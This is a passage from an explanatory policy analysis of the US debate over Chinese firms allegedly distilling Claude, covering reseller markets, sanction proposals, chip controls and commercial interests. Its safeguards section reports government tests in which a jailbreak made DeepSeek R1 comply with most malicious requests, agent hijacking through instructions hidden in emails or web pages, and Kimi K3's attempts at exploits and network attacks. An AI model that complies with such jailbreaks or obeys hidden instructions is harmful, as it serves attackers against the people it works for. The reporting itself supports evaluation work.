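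The agencies want cloud providers and aggregators to take part as well. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who should organize this or what legal protection the companies would need. It also says that competing AI companies have no established way to share such information. That overlooks the forum, but the larger network the agencies want does not seem to exist yet. Competitors who jointly decide which customers to refuse could face antitrust claims. A business that one provider wrongly flags might also have trouble with all the others.

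### Will the gray market adapt?

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, argued in July that the United States would not beat what he calls the distillation ecosystem. Uren points out that the gray market has many customers besides AI companies. These customers can pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers use free sign-up credits and sell customers' logs. The resellers would therefore stay in business even if no AI company hired them to distill a model, and the customers' logs would still be available for training.

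He thinks only an extreme measure would work. The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable in June probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the model. He expects the market to adjust to anything milder because so much money is involved. He considers action against particular companies more promising, but doubts that the US government would risk its relations with China.

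Uren is probably right that access will continue. Anthropic had banned accounts long before July, and resellers replaced them. But his argument is mainly about who can reach the models, and Anthropic's newer defenses also change what customers get from them. If a reseller's account no longer receives Claude's full reasoning, the reseller's logs won't contain it either. Accounts could remain plentiful and cheap while their output became less useful for training. Charging for blocked requests also makes it more expensive to keep probing for a weakness.

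Some evidence beyond Anthropic's own figures supports its claim that the defenses have an effect. Reuters' anonymous sources partly blamed safeguards for Z.AI's delay and said that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models. Their accounts are useful because the sources had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's public relations.

Moonshot's switch also supports part of Uren's argument, since the market did adjust. Anthropic warned in October that distillers would move to less protected models, and urged other developers and platforms to build their own defenses. A company that builds defenses loses paying customers, and much of the benefit goes to its competitors if the distillers can't find another good model to distill.

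The evidence also covers only a short period. Anthropic published its figures six weeks after it began applying its protection for Claude's reasoning to new accounts, so distillers had little time to respond. Even if they can't recover the reasoning, they will still have the code Claude writes and the commands it issues on a customer's computer. Anthropic can't hide those from a distiller who looks like a customer without making Claude useless to legitimate customers.

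## What do Americans disagree about?

Americans disagree about how severely the government should punish the Chinese companies accused of opening accounts under false names, and about whether to keep using the models those companies give away. Hardly anyone in Washington defends opening such accounts. The two questions are separate, because a model can be a security risk even if its maker never distilled anything. People began to argue about both at once in July 2026, when Bessent threatened sanctions and reports appeared that the administration might ban Chinese open-weight models.

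### The division within the administration

Officials had already fought over Chinese models in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open-source models. The NSA and the White House cyber office considered warning American companies about the Chinese developers. The White House also considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all these plans.

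Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and those worried about national security had gained influence. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, publicly disagreed with them and wrote that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

The administration settled on supporting open models while punishing covert distillation. "Open source is not open season on American IP," Bessent wrote. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation," according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

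This position appeals to both camps but is hard to carry out, because the accused companies also make many of the open models that Americans use. If the US imposed blocking sanctions on Moonshot, for example, American companies might have to stop using its Kimi models.

In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were considering a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. Disclosure could embarrass the US government too, because one of its websites had used an Alibaba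 model to search proposed regulations.

Bessent also disagrees with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chips, and wants to restrict China's access to them. Lutnick thinks selling American technology could make China dependent on US suppliers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026). *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter rules because he feared a trade war. Bessent complained that other officials wanted restrictions but "Commerce has the pen". The November rule on overseas computing was a victory for Bessent, but hours after its release Trump said he understood "both sides" and warned of a possible "blow-up with China".

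### Does copying remove the reward for research?

Just Security argues that American companies can afford frontier research only if they can sell the results. They spend billions on a model and try to recover the money from subscriptions and API fees. Moonshot risks little more than losing some accounts if it buys Claude's answers for a few million dollars and gives away a similar model. Anthropic would then earn less and have less reason to invest in its next model.

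The harm to research is mostly a forecast so far. After nearly two years of alleged distillation, American companies were still releasing stronger models and attracting investors. They might have attracted more investment without Chinese competition, but some of that competition would exist without distillation, because Chinese companies also design their own models and charge less.

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, wants to make distillation easier. He thinks stopping it is nearly impossible because it consists of asking a model questions. Willison (2026) quotes his proposal for a law that would treat collecting training data as fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum". The law would protect AI companies from copyright suits and let American developers of open models train on Claude's answers as freely as Anthropic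 trained on books.

Thompson's proposal is fairer to critics who side with authors against the AI companies than to authors themselves, who would lose their claims too. It would also worsen the incentive problem. Banning terms that forbid distillation for American companies alone would still help China, because a Chinese developer could download an open American model distilled from Claude and train on its answers without contacting Anthropic.

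### Chips, and Ted Lieu's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's July statement on open-weight models that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch and so lets China "partially evade chip bans". He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. The strength of this argument depends on how much distillation contributes, and Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows.

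Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected that the administration was threatening sanctions while allowing sales of powerful chips to China, according to IIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese companies in return for 25% of the revenue. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the other American chips allowed for sale in China.

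Lieu's point is a strong argument against the administration. If a chip shortage is holding Chinese companies back, selling them chips could easily undo whatever the government gained by punishing distillation. It is a weaker argument against penalties themselves, because Amodei and Just Security also support tighter chip controls.

Lutnick's argument about dependence is the best reply to Lieu, but it works only if China stays dependent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Waldvogel and colleagues that the more influential people in Beijing want to end China's reliance on Nvidia's chips.

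### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Just Security warns that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability but have weaker limits on its use, which could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In April, the State Department alleged that Chinese companies deliberately removed the protections.

There are good reasons to expect a distilled model to lose some of the original's safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that block them. A model trained on Claude's answers does not receive the classifiers. It can learn to refuse if its training data include refusals, but a company collecting code has little reason to keep them. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing tendency to refuse. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi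 et al., 2023) found that even harmless training examples could have this effect.

Government tests confirm that some Chinese models have weak safeguards. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, and the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page make an AI agent do harm.

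In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
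| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

K3 was therefore willing to help but much less capable. But its one complete attack shows that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the results don't show how K3's safeguards compare with those that ordinary Claude or GPT customers encounter.

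None of these tests shows that distillation caused the weakness. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have put little effort into safeguards, which a company that never distilled anything might also do. Separating the two causes would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers. Amodei himself writes that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models from any country.

A more defensible version of Just Security's argument is that distillation makes models with weak safeguards more capable. Penalties could then reduce the danger by slowing those models' progress, even if they didn't improve the safeguards.

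Kratsios had made a different claim in April, that distillation can remove protections that keep a model ideologically neutral. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. That is evidence of censorship, but distillation is an unlikely cause, because Chinese developers have to follow censorship rules wherever their training data come from.

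### Two plans for penalties

Both Just Security articles are by the same writer at the Law Reform Institute, who wants the government to increase the pressure in three steps:

1. Commerce would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and refuse most licenses, with an exception for discussions of AI safety.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the theft of American AI capabilities and could bar US cloud companies from providing the three with computing power for training. The Treasury would also freeze the property of executives and engineers who ran distillation campaigns, and of resellers who supplied the accounts.
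3. If the companies continued, the Treasury would freeze their property too, and could sanction foreign data centers that served them.

The government would state at each step what a company had to do to get the penalties lifted. Just Security thinks that imposing the harshest sanctions immediately would waste this leverage and might provoke Beijing to restrict rare earths, some of which the United States can't yet process in significant quantities.

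Moonshot would probably struggle to prove that it had stopped distilling Claude. Anthropic might notice fewer suspicious accounts, but Moonshot could still be buying logs of Claude's answers from resellers. A reliable check would probably require access to Moonshot's training data, which the company would be reluctant to give a foreign government.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and former State Department adviser, proposes that CAISI or another independent body develop the ability to confirm a distillation attack before the government punishes anyone. Most of the evidence used to identify attackers comes from the companies that complain about them. According to Just Security, however, the existing record is probably enough to put companies on the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause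 to believe" that a company threatens American interests.

Fedasiuk would then sanction companies that used fake accounts and evasion on a large scale, but not those that distilled open models or trained on public web pages. He concedes that determined companies would work through intermediaries and that penalties would slow China's progress without stopping it. His aim is to make distillation more expensive and reduce its scale.

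One part of Fedasiuk's plan is legally risky. He wants the theft of trade secrets to trigger sanctions, but no court has accepted his theory that Claude's behavior across millions of conversations is a trade secret. A rule based only on fraudulent access would avoid that problem.

Fedasiuk also wants American companies to disclose which models they build on, and he wants the government to support American open-weight models. For example, the Pentagon could promise to buy services based on them, and the public research computing program could reserve capacity for their developers. An official task force estimated that the program would cost $2.6 billion over six years, before any addition for open models. Fedasiuk expects the AI companies to do more themselves, because their APIs are "embarrassingly porous".

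Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, is more concerned about Americans using Chinese models than about how China trains them. Cotton (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 29 July to propose banning federal contractors from using Chinese models, tightening chip controls and supporting American open models. He warned of backdoors but did not mention distillation.

Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models. The figure probably comes from a remark by the investor Martin Casado, who was talking only about startups that use open models. He estimated that 20 to 30% of startups do, so the share using Chinese models would be 16 to 24%.

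### Who wants Chinese models to stay available?

Nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios in July. They want "continued access" to open models from around the world as well as strong American ones, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. Suhail Doshi, who founded one of the startups, predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to buy from Anthropic. Harry Godfrey, the association's director, asked for targeted measures rather than sweeping ones.

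Doshi's prediction is hard to take literally, since a startup could switch to an American open model or pay more for a closed one. But some businesses that depend on cheap AI would surely fail, and the survivors would have less bargaining power. The startups' letter is a stronger objection to a ban, which the administration says it isn't seriously considering, than to narrow penalties that wouldn't affect published weights.

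Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he said that "learning from AI, learning from other sources of knowledge, is fundamental to intelligence". He thinks that companies can run Chinese models safely in isolated systems, and that outside researchers make open models more secure by finding their weaknesses.

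People often quote Huang's remark about intelligence as a defense of the accused companies, but he also said that companies should face consequences for violating contracts or privacy, which is close to the administration's official position. The remark is a reply to people who consider distillation wrong in itself, and it doesn't settle what to do about a company that used false accounts.

Huang's influence was in doubt for part of November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he resigned amid allegations of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but the episode drew attention to chip smuggling and strengthened calls for a harder line on China.

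### Commercial interests

Most of the companies in this debate would make or save money if the government took their advice:

| Company or group | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Punish industrial-scale distillation, restrict chips, test all highly capable models | Cheap Chinese models compete with Claude |
| OpenAI | Act against distillation, but keep open models available | Chinese models compete with GPT, but a ban could lead to more government control over releases |
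| Nvidia | Let Americans use Chinese models | More use of AI means more demand for chips |
| The startups | Use narrow safeguards instead of a ban | Chinese models reduce their costs |
| Hugging Face | Distillation is "a very small factor" in Chinese progress | It distributes open models |

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in keeping out low-priced competitors, and The Next Web wrote that the two companies had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models, but did not say which labs.

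OpenAI and Anthropic take milder positions in public. OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models (Microsoft, 2026). *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may fear government control of its own releases. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that a ban would not address his main security concerns.

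Anthropic could still benefit from the measures it does support. Penalties for distillation would slow some of its competitors. Mandatory testing would probably be harder on developers of open models, because they can't withdraw or repair copies that people have already downloaded. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which would protect most startups and universities but not a company releasing a model like K3.

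### Facts and aims

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could measure how much Claude's answers improve a large model, and whether they weaken its safeguards. If the improvement were small, Just Security and Amodei would have a much weaker case for penalties as a way to protect chip controls. Cotton and Huang disagree about another factual question, whether a company can detect or contain a backdoor in downloaded weights. Cotton thinks audits offer limited assurance, while Huang trusts isolation and outside inspection.

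It is harder to test whether penalties would deter distillation. Z.AI's time on the Entity List is poor evidence, because Commerce did not list the company for distillation or offer to take it off the list if it stopped.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. A startup wants the cheapest model that works, and Cotton wants Americans to depend on American models even if they cost more. Thompson cares more about spreading what AI companies learn than about protecting their revenue. Bessent and Lutnick disagree partly about the factual question of whether chip sales create dependence, but also about how much trouble with Beijing the United States should accept to stay ahead. Trump told reporters in November that "you can't say either is wrong or right".
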